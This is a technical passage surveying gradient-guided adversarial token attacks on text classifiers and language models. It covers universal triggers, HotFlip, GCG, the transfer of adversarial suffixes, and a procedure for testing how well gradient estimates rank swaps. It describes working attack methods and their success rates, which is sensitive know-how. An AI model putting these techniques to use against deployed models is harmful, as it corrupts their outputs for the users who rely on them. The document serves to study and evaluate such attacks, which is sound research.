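Averaging the gradients works because every text has the same trigger token at a given position, so the difference E_b − E_a is the same for every text. Its dot product with the average gradient therefore equals the average of the separate estimates. One matrix product can then score the whole vocabulary for the whole batch.

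In the fourth step, the search compares beams by their measured loss on the current batch, whereas HotFlip uses a running sum of estimates. The search uses the gradient only to choose which tokens to test with a forward pass. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues kept 20 candidate tokens per position and a single beam. They found that extra beams helped little with classifiers but considerably with models that answer questions about a passage.

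The method needs adjusting for some models. ELMo, a 2018 system, builds a word's embedding from the surrounding words, so it has no fixed list of word embeddings to choose from. Wallace and colleagues replaced characters instead, since ELMo's character embeddings do not depend on context. For models that split words into pieces, a new token can change how the model splits the text around it, so after each replacement they converted the trigger back into text and split it again. They report that this rarely affected the search, because triggers are short.

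They also tried projected gradient descent, which moves each trigger embedding a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and then picks the nearest real token. The linear estimate converged faster, and they used it in all their experiments. It was probably faster because a small step often ends closest to the token where it started, while the linear estimate compares every token in the vocabulary, however far away.

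Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the search on SST and found a large difference between the two approaches. Their classifier labelled 91% of positive reviews correctly. A three-word trigger from the linear estimate reduced this to 8.6%, but one from a gradient step and a nearest-neighbour search reduced it only to 68%. Choosing among random triggers by their measured loss, which requires no gradients, worked almost as well as the linear estimate. It reduced accuracy to 11.3%, a difference of twelve reviews out of 444. The gap was wider for negative reviews, where accuracy was 9.3% with the linear estimate and 20.3% with random triggers.

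The triggers in this rerun contained openly negative words such as "lifeless". Simply putting "bad bad bad" in front of the positive reviews lowered accuracy to 38%, so part of the drop in accuracy from the triggers may be a sensible response to the added words. It is also much easier to find a strongly negative word at random than a neutral one that misleads the model.

### What the triggers did to classifiers

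Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem in their own test on film reviews by using a word list to exclude sentiment words. Their trigger for making positive reviews look negative was three words with no obvious connection to sentiment, one of them an actor's surname. Putting these words in front of positive reviews lowered an LSTM classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger lowered it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. A three-word trigger for negative reviews lowered accuracy on those from 86.6% to 23.6%.

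The second test used sentence pairs from SNLI, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Wallace and colleagues put a single word in front of the second sentence. To find the words, they averaged the gradients of two models, ESIM and a decomposable attention model (DA). They then tested the words on a third model, a version of DA with ELMo embeddings, which they had not used in the search. The table gives each model's accuracy without a trigger and its average accuracy with the five best words for each label.

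| True label | ESIM (used in the search) | DA (used in the search) | DA with ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| Neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.1% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| Contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

The attack worked about as well on the held-out model as on DA. The most effective word for entailment pairs was "nobody", which made DA label 99.43% of them as contradictions.

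Wallace and colleagues traced much of this success to the dataset. SNLI's contradictions use some words far more often than its other sentences do, and "nobody" has the strongest statistical link to the contradiction label of any word in the data. An attacker could have found such words by counting, without a gradient. When Wallace and colleagues put the words most closely tied to contradiction in front of entailment sentences, "no" cut DA's accuracy to 2.26% and "tv" to 1.45%. The triggers transferred so well because all three models had learned this shortcut from the same sentences.

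The low accuracy on entailment may overstate the number of real errors. Putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence makes it ungrammatical, but a human reader might still decide that it no longer follows from the first.

### How far triggers transfer

Transfer matters to an attacker who cannot compute gradients on the target model but can train or download a similar one. Wallace and colleagues had less consistent results on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. They searched for sequences that would make BiDAF, a reading model from 2016, give an answer of their choice. The sequence for "where" questions, with "new york" as the planted answer, succeeded 46.7% of the time on BiDAF but only 5.9% to 9.4% of the time on three other models. They then searched again using the average gradient of two BiDAF models trained from different random starting points. Success rose from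 5.9% to 30.7% on the version of BiDAF with ELMo but fell from 9.4% to 8.4% on a character-based version. Deleting some of the tokens around the planted answer raised the ELMo figure further, to 51.3%, but deletions always made the sequences less effective on BiDAF, apparently because some of the tokens depended on quirks of the model used in the search.

In later tests on sentiment classifiers, transfer was also substantial but incomplete. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), triggers made for an LSTM lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%, and triggers transferred between classifiers trained on SST and IMDB reviews lowered accuracy by 18% to 34%. *MINIMAL* (2021) describes a way to find triggers without the model's data. Those triggers cut a second sentiment model's accuracy by more than 50% for both labels, compared with more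 than 70% on the model used to find them.

Newer architectures still have this weakness. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that five trigger tokens lowered DistilBERT's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and that triggers transferred easily between models in some cases. However, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open language models and found that triggers optimised with gradients transferred inconsistently, even between two sizes of the same model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that transfer depends on the model, the prompt and the suffix, and that suffixes can transfer better from one model to another than in reverse. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input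 Optimisation* (2026) reports better transfer to models of similar or smaller size than to larger ones.

*Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, by Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), measured transfer between three small language models on ordinary classification tasks. Their method adjusts weights over the possible tokens, like the rejected gradient version of Charmer. They learned a four-token suffix on Qwen2-1.5B and added it to prompts without worked examples. On a paraphrase task, it lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points on Qwen2-1.5B, 45 on Phi-1.5 and 41 on TinyLlama. On a test of physical common sense, it lowered accuracy by 6 points or less on all three. When the prompt included four worked examples, Phi-1.5's accuracy on the paraphrase task did not fall.

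Suffixes of four, six and ten tokens all lowered Phi-1.5's accuracy on the paraphrase task by exactly 45.3 points. Three different suffixes are unlikely to cause the same number of errors by chance, so each one probably made the model give the same answer to almost every question.

Soor and colleagues also ran the 2019 trigger method for comparison, and it had little effect. Without worked examples, it lowered accuracy by three points or less in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. This result is weak evidence about the linear estimate for two reasons. They describe the method as following the gradient and then picking the nearest token, which resembles the projected gradient descent that Wallace and colleagues found slower. They also required one suffix to work on all five tasks.

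Gradient-guided edits can also fail to transfer between models when the aim is to improve a model's answers. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2026) uses gradients to refine prompts for extracting facts from text. Moving a refined prompt to a different model helped in only three of eight cases, which the paper attributes to the method's reliance on one model's losses and gradients.

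A trigger may also transfer between tasks within a single model. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question about a document by giving a probability for each permitted answer. Its weights are secret, so they could not compute gradients. Instead, for each of nine datasets, each with its own question, they randomly changed the words of a suffix and kept the versions that most raised the average probability of the wrong answer on ten documents. The suffixes changed the answer on 114 of 264 new documents from the same datasets (43%), while a neutral note changed none.

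When Liu and colleagues tested each suffix on the other eight datasets, the suffixes changed 18% of the answers on average, but the results varied widely. One suffix, found on scientific papers with a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets, including one that asked whether news texts were about sports. Eight of the nine suffixes contained a word for the negative answer and none named the subject of the question, which may explain why some worked on unrelated questions.

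## Checking how well the gradient estimate matches the true change

To measure how accurate HotFlip's estimates were, a tester has to run the model on some of the candidates and compare the true changes in loss with the predicted ones, because the attack's success rates do not show this. Estimates can get the size of a change wrong, which matters when an attack adds them up over several edits. They can also rank the candidates in the wrong order, which matters whenever an attack keeps only the highest-ranked ones.

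### What the linear estimate leaves out

Write δ for the step from the old token's embedding to the new one's, E_b − E_a, and g for the embedding gradient at that place. The true change in loss is

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + R.

The first term is HotFlip's estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives how fast each entry of the gradient changes as the embedding moves. The second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, therefore measures how much the loss curves along the step. R is the sum of all terms of third order and higher.

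The error depends on this curvature and on the distance between the two embeddings. If d is the distance and u is a unit vector in the direction of the step, the estimate is d(g · u) and the second-order term is ½d²(uᵀHu). Doubling the distance therefore doubles the estimate but quadruples the second-order term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) applies the same expansion to changes inside language models and shows that R is at most L₃d³/6, where L₃ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the step. The estimate is usually the largest of the three terms when the new token is close to the old one, but the terms left out of the estimate can be larger when the new token is distant.

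Only the embeddings show which swaps are long, because every swap between one-hot vectors has the same length.

The step from one-hot vectors to embeddings is linear, so all the curvature comes from the model's later layers. In a transformer, one source is attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others. The softmax function turns a set of scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one weight is already close to 1, a small change in the scores barely moves any of the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change can still shift nearly all the weight to another token, so a swap that causes this shift may have a large effect even though its estimate is near zero. *AtP* (2024) describes this problem for changes to a model's internal values and addresses it by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the linear approximation only for the layers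 after them.

Correcting a single layer may not be enough. Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network's response to that neuron. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

### Three candidates in the wrong order

A small example shows how curvature can reverse a ranking. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, e₁ and e₂, and the loss is

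L = e₁ − e₁² + 0.5e₂.

The current token is at (0, 0), where the gradient is (1, 0.5). The tester wants to raise the loss and has three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Distance | Estimate | Second-order term | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| B | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| C | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The estimates rank the candidates A, B, C, but the true order is C, B, A. A tester who relied on the estimates would choose A and lower the loss by 2.

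The Hessian has −2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the second-order term is −e₁². Adding it to the estimate gives exactly the true change for all three candidates, because this loss has no terms above second order.

C is almost twice as far from the current token as B, yet its estimate is exact because the loss is linear in the direction of e₂. Distance causes errors only when the loss curves between the current token and the candidate.

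The tester can see the problem with A by moving towards it gradually. A tenth of the way there, the estimate is 0.2 and the true change is 0.16. Halfway there, the estimate is 1 but the true change is back to 0. The gradient gives the correct slope at the start of the path, but the loss later stops rising and falls.

### Edits made at the same time

If an attack changes two tokens at once, the second-order error has three parts:

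½ δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀH₂₂δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂.

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the two steps, H₁₁ and H₂₂ contain the second derivatives at each place, and H₁₂ contains those that involve both places. The last term is the interaction between the edits, and it can be large even when the estimate for each edit alone is exact.

In the review that called a film both "superb" and "wonderful", either word was enough for a positive label. A simple model of its loss is L = 3pq, where p goes from 0 to 1 when the attacker replaces "superb", and q does the same for "wonderful". At the original text, both slopes are 0, which is correct for each edit alone because neither changes the loss by itself. Making both edits raises the loss by 3, all of it from the interaction between them.

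Once the attacker has replaced "superb", p is 1 and the slope for q is 3. In general, the gradient after an edit v is roughly the old gradient plus Hv, so the new gradient that HotFlip computes at each step reflects the interaction.

HotFlip does not apply this correction to insertions and deletions. It uses one gradient to estimate the effects of all five flips that turn "ships" into "hips", so the sum of the estimates omits the ten interactions between pairs of flips. Omitting interactions affects the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues less. The search ignores any changes just made to the first two tokens when it shortlists candidates for the third, but it then measures the loss of the whole trigger, which includes every interaction.

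### How large the errors are

*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) compares predicted and true changes for word swaps. The method alters training texts so that models learn nothing useful from them, and it uses the gradient to find words that lower the loss. The paper gives these figures for an LSTM classifier of film reviews:

| State of the classifier | Loss before | Loss after | True change | Predicted change |
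|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
| Trained to rely on a planted clue | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained to rely on a planted clue | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The predictions had the right sign, but the true changes were 11 to about 300 times larger. The loss probably stays nearly flat close to the original word and falls steeply once the embedding gets near the clue.

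Most of the other measurements come from research on how models work internally. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's output with its output on a different input, run the rest of the model and record the change in the result. Attribution patching estimates that change from a gradient, using the same first-order formula that HotFlip uses for tokens. These studies show how a linear estimate behaves when the step is large and many layers follow it, although they do not measure token swaps directly.

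The results vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were on average about twice as large. For one badly overestimated effect, moving gradually from the old value to the new one gave a curve that flattened out, much like the path to candidate A. In π0.5, a robot-control model, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and true effects (rank correlation 0.097). The kind of change with the largest positive estimate had a negative true effect.

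Zhang and Wang tested whether the second-order term corrects such errors. For the five components with the largest true effects, they expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. The model has to complete a sentence with the right one of two names in the names task, and a factual statement in the facts task.

| Model and task | Linear estimate | With second-order term | With second-order term, in five steps |
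|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The second-order term reduced the error in nearly all the tests but doubled it on Pythia, where the steps were unusually long and the correction overshot. Splitting the step into five shorter ones and correcting each fixed this. Neither version helped much on the facts task. That task replaced a word with a random token, while the names task swapped one name for another, so the larger errors on the facts task may be partly due to the greater distance between the original token and its replacement.

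Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ and differentiating the result again. This requires one forward and two backward passes for each step δ. For a token swap, a single forward pass on the changed text gives the exact score, so the second-order term is more useful for explaining the gradient estimate's error than for ranking candidates.

Estimates can rank components fairly well even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong. Zhang and Wang report a Kendall rank correlation of 0.72 between estimated and true effects for Gemma 2 2B on the facts task, even though the average error on its five most important components was 52%. The lowest correlation was 0.35, for Pythia 410M. Even a good overall ranking can misplace an important component. In GPT-2, the component with the seventh-largest true effect ranked 27th by estimated effect because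 its estimate was 4.4 times too small.

### Does a better rank mean a better token?

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) made the most complete comparison for token swaps in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They tried every word in a BERT classifier's vocabulary of about 30,000 at every position in a sample of texts, which took 197 GPU hours for AG News and 115 for film reviews. In 9.1% of text-word pairs for AG News and 16.2% for film reviews, putting the word in at least one position made the classifier err.

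Their faster method sorts the swaps by gradient estimate, tests them in that order and stops after a set number of failures in a row. It then tries words that have already worked on other texts. This search found 8.5% and 13.6%, or roughly 93% and 84% of the vulnerable pairs. The result does not come from the gradient alone, since the second stage chooses words without it. Xu and colleagues also did not test a random order for comparison. Still, the search could hardly have found so many pairs while stopping so early if the estimates had been useless.

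Xu and colleagues also improved the estimate by replacing the word at each position with a mask token, which BERT's training uses to mark a missing word, and computing the gradient there. For the same computing time, this came closer to the exhaustive search than a gradient at the original word did, probably because the mask is a more neutral starting point. However, each position needs its own forward and backward pass, whereas HotFlip needs only one of each for the whole text.

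*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) reports less encouraging results on a different problem, finding text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction in the model's internal values that often corresponds to a recognisable topic or word. The paper examines the gradient estimate used by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method that shortlists tokens by gradient and then runs the model on a random sample of them.

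For each of 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues took the most and the least successful of six earlier GCG searches and replayed them. Along these fixed paths, they generated new one-token changes in batches of 128. Half of each batch came from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, and the other half came from the model's next-token predictions. They recorded which changes increased the feature's activation and where the gradient had ranked them.

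Within the top 1,024 tokens, a swap near the bottom of the ranking was about as likely to help as one near the top. The best ranks did contain a few swaps that helped far more than the rest, so a tester who tries only the first few tokens may find one of these. But most swaps near the top will be no better than those further down.

Many of the helpful tokens from the model's own predictions were near the top of the gradient ranking. Another group of helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting, was at the very bottom, where no shortlist would include them.

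When Cardoso and colleagues instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better ranks did contain more improvements. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a shortlist of the top 1,024 is the best-ranked 0.4%. The estimate can separate promising tokens from poor ones across the vocabulary without correctly ordering those within the shortlist. Suppose estimates range from −2 to 2 over the whole vocabulary but only from 1.8 to 2 within the shortlist. An error of 0.5 either way would then barely change the overall ranking but would scramble the order of the shortlist.

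The replayed searches may also make the estimate look somewhat worse than it is. GCG had used the gradient to guide them, so they had probably already used up some of the swaps that the gradient ranks well.

In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) also measured how well the gradient orders tokens within a shortlist. They ran a 100-step search that edited a single token. At every tenth step, they took the 64 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, ran the model on each, and ranked them again by true loss. This gave 640 pairs of ranks. The concordance correlation coefficient for these pairs was 0.044, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means none and −1 means a reversed order.

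Both sets of ranks run from 1 to 64 at every step, so the coefficient here equals an ordinary rank correlation. If the true order were unrelated to the gradient, chance would typically produce values within about 0.04 of zero. The gradient order within the top 64 was therefore no better than random, as far as this test can detect.

Li and colleagues tested only candidates from the shortlist, so they did not measure whether the top 64 were better than the rest of the vocabulary. Cardoso and colleagues' random draws suggest that the estimate is mainly useful for choosing the shortlist. The test also covered only one edited token, so it does not show how well the estimate compares swaps at different positions.

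### Staying close to the current token

Since errors grow with distance, one remedy is to favour tokens close to the current one. Li and colleagues did this by adding a penalty proportional to the distance between the two embeddings. With a penalty of 10 per unit of distance, the correlation within the top 64 rose from 0.044 to 0.285, which is still weak but far outside the range expected by chance.

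The penalty lowers the score of every distant token, including those whose estimates are accurate. This moves uncertain candidates down the list but does not correct the error, which grows with the square of the distance and can go in either direction. In the three-candidate example, a penalty of 1 per unit of distance changes the scores to 0 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.5 for C. This avoids A, a very poor choice, but B now comes first instead of C, and no penalty of this kind can put C first.

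Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, go further and leave distant tokens out altogether. They look for glitch tokens, which a language model handles so erratically that it often cannot even repeat them. Their search asks the model to repeat a token and measures the entropy of its prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible answers. Each round has four steps:

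1. Compute the entropy and its gradient at the current token.
2. Find the 32 unchecked tokens whose embeddings are closest to it, and estimate the entropy of each.
3. Run the model on the eight with the highest estimates.
4. Move to the one with the highest measured entropy and start again.

Across ten language models, GlitchMiner found an average of 612 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 tokens it checked. Magikarp, which looks for unusual embeddings and uses no gradients, found 554. GlitchMiner found fewer when Wu and colleagues removed the restriction to nearby tokens, and generally also when they enlarged the neighbourhood. They attribute this to the Taylor approximation, which becomes less accurate further from the current token.

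Another possible explanation is that glitch tokens cluster together in the embedding space, as earlier research had found. A search that stays near one will tend to find others, even if its estimates are no more accurate than those of a wider search. Wu and colleagues could not separate the two effects by counting the glitch tokens found. They would have had to compare estimated with measured entropy at different distances.

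A local search also can't swap a token directly for one whose embedding is far away. It can reach a distant token only through a series of nearer ones, each good enough for the search to accept. This matters less when the rules allow only words with similar embeddings, as in HotFlip's word attack, because many of the permitted substitutes are close anyway. But a search for a universal trigger has no reason to stay near its starting filler, "the the the", and the most damaging tokens may be far away.

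Exact scores can make up for some of the error in a local search. In the example, B and C are the two tokens closest to the current one. The estimates rank B first, but running the model on both shows that C is better.

### A test of estimate quality

Published measurements differ too much for a tester to assume the estimate will work on a new model. In one controlled setting in 2025, a shortlist chosen by gradient did not clearly beat one chosen at random. The following test compares the two on the tester's own model and data.

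1. Choose about 30 texts of the kind the attack will use, and switch off dropout. Include some that an attack has already partly changed, because the estimate may get better or worse as a search goes on.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass on each text, and compute HotFlip's estimate for every permitted swap, including the subtraction for the old token.
3. For each text, draw 1,000 candidates at random from the whole vocabulary and all editable places, without looking at the estimates. Run the model on each one and subtract the original loss to get the true change.
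4. Rank the 1,000 candidates by estimate and again by true change, and compute the rank correlation.
5. Mark the ten candidates with the best true changes, and count how many of them are among the 100 with the best estimates.

Spearman's rank correlation is

1 − 6Σr² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of candidates, r is the difference between a candidate's two ranks, and Σ adds up the squares of these differences. For A, B and C, the differences are 2, 0 and 2, which gives 1 − 48/24 = −1, a complete reversal.

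The baseline for the count in step 5 is a shortlist of 100 candidates chosen at random from the same 1,000. On average it contains one of the ten best candidates, but about 7% of the time it contains three or more, so a good result on one text proves little. Over 30 texts, random shortlists would contain about 30 of the 300 best candidates, and rarely more than 40. If the gradient shortlists contain 100, the estimate is clearly useful, but 35 would not be good evidence that it beats chance.

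The test takes about 30,000 forward passes, or half a minute at a thousand passes a second. With a small edit set, such as the single-character swaps in the Soweto sentence, the tester can score every candidate instead of a sample. With a large edit set, the sample will probably miss the best swaps. For example, twenty editable places and a vocabulary of 50,000 give a million candidates, and the ten best in a sample of 1,000 represent roughly the best 1% of them. The estimate could be good at finding that 1% and still miss the few strongest swaps.

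The errors for the candidates with the highest estimates may not be typical, so checking only those candidates can mislead, although it saves time because the attack will need their scores anyway. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, adjusted a set of estimates by the median error of the top-ranked ones, which increased the average error in eight of nine settings. When they took the median from a small sample spread over all the ranks, the average error was up to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Such an adjustment adds the same amount to every unchecked estimate, so it can make their sizes more accurate but doesn't change their order.

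It is still worth separately checking the 100 candidates with the highest estimates in the whole edit set. The rank correlation between their estimates and the true changes shows whether the order within a shortlist is informative. If it is close to zero, as Li and colleagues found, the tester gains nothing by trying the top of the shortlist first and should score all of it or a random part.

If the estimates do badly, the next step is to rule out a mistake in the code. One test is to move the embedding 1% of the way towards a candidate, run the model on the result, and compare the change in loss with 1% of the estimate. The two should nearly match, unless the change is so small that rounding errors hide it. For candidate A, the change is 0.0196 and 1% of the estimate is 0.02. A large mismatch on most candidates usually means the code uses the wrong sign, the wrong loss or the wrong row of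 the embedding matrix.

If the estimates match at 1% of the distance but fail at the full distance, the tester can group the candidates by distance and compute the rank correlation for each group. A high correlation for near tokens and a low one for distant tokens would justify a distance penalty or a local search. If the correlation is low even for the nearest tokens, restricting the search to them will not help, and it is better to choose candidates by forward passes.

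## Shortlisting by gradient and deciding by forward pass

The gradient estimate takes almost no compute per candidate and can often separate promising candidates from poor ones, but it is too unreliable to choose the final edit. A forward pass gives the true loss, but for only one candidate. Most later methods therefore rank the candidates by gradient, keep a shortlist, run the model on each shortlisted text and make the edit with the best measured loss. The search for universal triggers already worked this way, whereas HotFlip relied on estimates alone.

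The forward passes let the search reject a swap that has a high estimate but actually lowers the loss. They can't correct an underestimate that keeps a candidate off the shortlist, because the search runs the model only on shortlisted candidates. In the three-candidate example, a shortlist of two contains A and B. After exact scoring, the search rejects A and picks B, which raises the loss by 0.35, but it misses C, which would have raised it by 0.5.

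When the aim is to raise the loss, the shortfall in one round has two parts:

[J(best candidate) − J(best on shortlist)] + [J(best on shortlist) − J(chosen)].

In the example, the first bracket is 0.15 and the second is 0. The second is always 0 if the attack scores the whole shortlist exactly and the model always gives the same output for the same text. Only a better or longer shortlist can reduce the first.

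### Choosing the place or choosing the replacement

Some methods use the gradient to choose which words to change, and forward passes to choose the replacements. This suits long texts with few permitted substitutes. A 500-word article with 15 paraphrases for each word has 7,500 possible one-word edits. Limiting the search to the five words with the largest gradients leaves 75. These methods use only the gradient's size at each word, so the gradient doesn't have to predict the effect of any particular swap. TextAttack's documentation lists a 2021 attack of this kind, designed for adversarial training.

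Other methods fix the positions in advance and use the gradient to choose replacements from the whole vocabulary. This suits triggers and prompts, where a few positions can each hold any token. With ten positions and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about half a million one-token swaps. The size of the gradient at a position is the same for every candidate token, so the search needs a separate estimate for each swap.

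The two approaches also miss different candidates. A search that picks the wrong words to replace never tries any paraphrases of the words it should have picked, while one that leaves a good token off the list for a position may still have another token there with a similar effect.

### Why greedy search might work

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, analysed the search mathematically before building an attack that chooses words by gradient. In their version, each word has a list of permitted paraphrases, and the attacker may replace at most m words to maximise the score for a chosen wrong label.

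They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This holds even if the classifier's score is a convex function of the word embeddings. The proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

The first-order version of the problem is easy. If the attacker replaces the score with its Taylor approximation at the original text, the predicted gain from a set of replacements is

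Σ (new embedding − old embedding) · g_i,

with one term for each replaced word. No term depends on any other, so the attacker can find the best paraphrase for each word separately, sort the words by predicted gain and take the top m. What makes the exact problem hard is the interactions between words, which the approximation leaves out. Lei and colleagues also consider the approximation unnatural for text, because it requires the new word's embedding to be very close to the old one's.

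They proposed a different simplifying assumption. Let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by replacing words only at the places in a set S. Adding a place to S never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that word unchanged. The function f is submodular if adding a place to a small set gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y) whenever Y contains X but not i.

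If f is submodular, meaning that returns diminish as places are added, a greedy search that always adds the most useful place achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with m places. The proof uses the gap between the search's current score and the score of the best set of m places. Adding all m of those places to the current set would close the gap. Because returns diminish, at least one of them would close at least 1/m of the gap alone, and the greedy search adds a place at least as good. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

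Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simple kinds of network. One is a convolutional network whose windows of words do not overlap, with no dropout or softmax and no negative weights in the last layer. The proof for this network holds only if replacements do not weaken any filter's response. The other is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and a non-decreasing, concave activation function. The classifiers they attacked were more complicated, a convolutional network with dropout and an LSTM with 512 hidden units.

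Texts that violate the assumption are also easy to find. In the review that called a film both "superb" and "wonderful", the second change gains far more once the attacker has made the first, so the 63% guarantee does not apply.

Even when f is submodular, an ordinary greedy attack may fall short of the guarantee. Computing f(S) exactly means finding the best combination of paraphrases at all the places in S. With 15 paraphrases at each of five places, plus the option to leave each word unchanged, there are 16⁵ combinations, or more than a million. Ordinary greedy attacks avoid this search by fixing each replacement before choosing the next, so they may miss the best combination even when they choose the right places.

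### Lei and colleagues' experiment

Their attack has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient for the current text and measure its length at each word's embedding.
2. Take the five words with the largest gradients.
3. Run the classifier on every combination of permitted paraphrases for these words, including combinations that leave some of them unchanged.
4. Keep the text with the highest score for the wrong label, and repeat until the score passes 0.7 or the attack reaches its limit on changed words.

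In their full attack, Lei and colleagues also paraphrased whole sentences, but they chose the paraphrases by exact scores alone. A paraphrase usually has a different number of words, so the original sentence's gradients may no longer line up with the right word positions.

To compare search methods, they dropped the sentence changes and gave three attacks the same lists of paraphrases. The first was a greedy search that replaced one word at a time using exact scores, the second was an earlier gradient-based attack, and the third was their own combination. The target was a convolutional network trained on News (real and fake news articles), Trec07p (emails, many of them spam) or Yelp reviews. The table gives each attack's success rate and time. The paper gives no unit for the times, but Lei's slides from an April 2019 talk label them as seconds, presumably per text.

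| Data | Words the attack may replace | Exact greedy | Gradient alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 5% | 26.2% (0.79 s) | 9.9% (0.13 s) | 39.7% (0.26 s) |
| News | 20% | 28.4% (1.46 s) | 12.8% (0.21 s) | 45.4% (0.31 s) |
| Trec07p | 5% | 5.1% (0.19 s) | 0.9% (0.03 s) | 12.9% (0.07 s) |
| Trec07p | 20% | 24.9% (0.33 s) | 3.4% (0.05 s) | 45.3% (0.09 s) |
| Yelp | 5% | 12.7% (0.15 s) | 4.2% (0.02 s) | 20.7% (0.02 s) |
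| Yelp | 20% | 45.0% (0.21 s) | 9.1% (0.03 s) | 55.9% (0.05 s) |

On News, with 20% of words replaceable, the combined attack took about a fifth as long as the exact greedy search and succeeded far more often. A shortlist is expected to save time. The higher success rate is more surprising, because a shortlist can only remove options from a search that would otherwise score everything, so something else must have helped the combined attack.

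One likely cause is that it changes up to five words together, while the greedy search changes one at a time. A joint change can replace both "superb" and "wonderful", even though neither replacement helps alone. The greedy search's results on News fit this explanation. Raising its limit from 5% to 20% of words nearly doubled its running time but added only two percentage points to its success rate, so most of the later edits achieved little.

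Noise could also explain those wasted edits. Lei's slides describe the classifier as having 5% dropout. Testers normally switch dropout off after training, but if it stayed on during the attacks, the exact scores were noisy and the greedy search may often have picked candidates that scored well by chance. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good candidates will score about 3.2σ above its true value on average. An edit that is really better by σ or even 2σ can easily score lower than that.

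The same noise would have affected the combined attack, but that attack chose up to five word changes at once, while the greedy search made five separate choices. Changing several words together also tends to move the score further, so noise would probably have mattered less. The comparison cannot separate the effect of joint changes from any effect of noise. A cleaner experiment would keep dropout off and have both searches change five words jointly, one choosing them by gradient and the other by forward passes.

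A tester whose model must keep dropout on can use the same random pattern for every candidate in a batch. The scores are then comparable, although the winner may do better under that pattern than under others. Averaging each leading candidate's score over 25 runs cuts the noise to a fifth.

The reported times also suggest that the search in step 3 was smaller than it could have been. The lists held up to 15 paraphrases per word, and no classifier of this kind could have processed a million combinations in 0.31 seconds. Most words probably had far fewer permitted paraphrases, or the program tried fewer combinations than the published algorithm does.

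### AutoPrompt

A search that picks tokens from the whole vocabulary can improve a model's answers as well as damage them. In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used one to find out what language models had learned before being trained for a particular task. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. To classify a film review, for example, they added a few extra tokens and a blank to the end, then compared the probabilities the model gave to words associated with each label, such as "marvelous" for positive. The search adjusts the extra tokens, which are the same for every review, to raise the probability of the right label.

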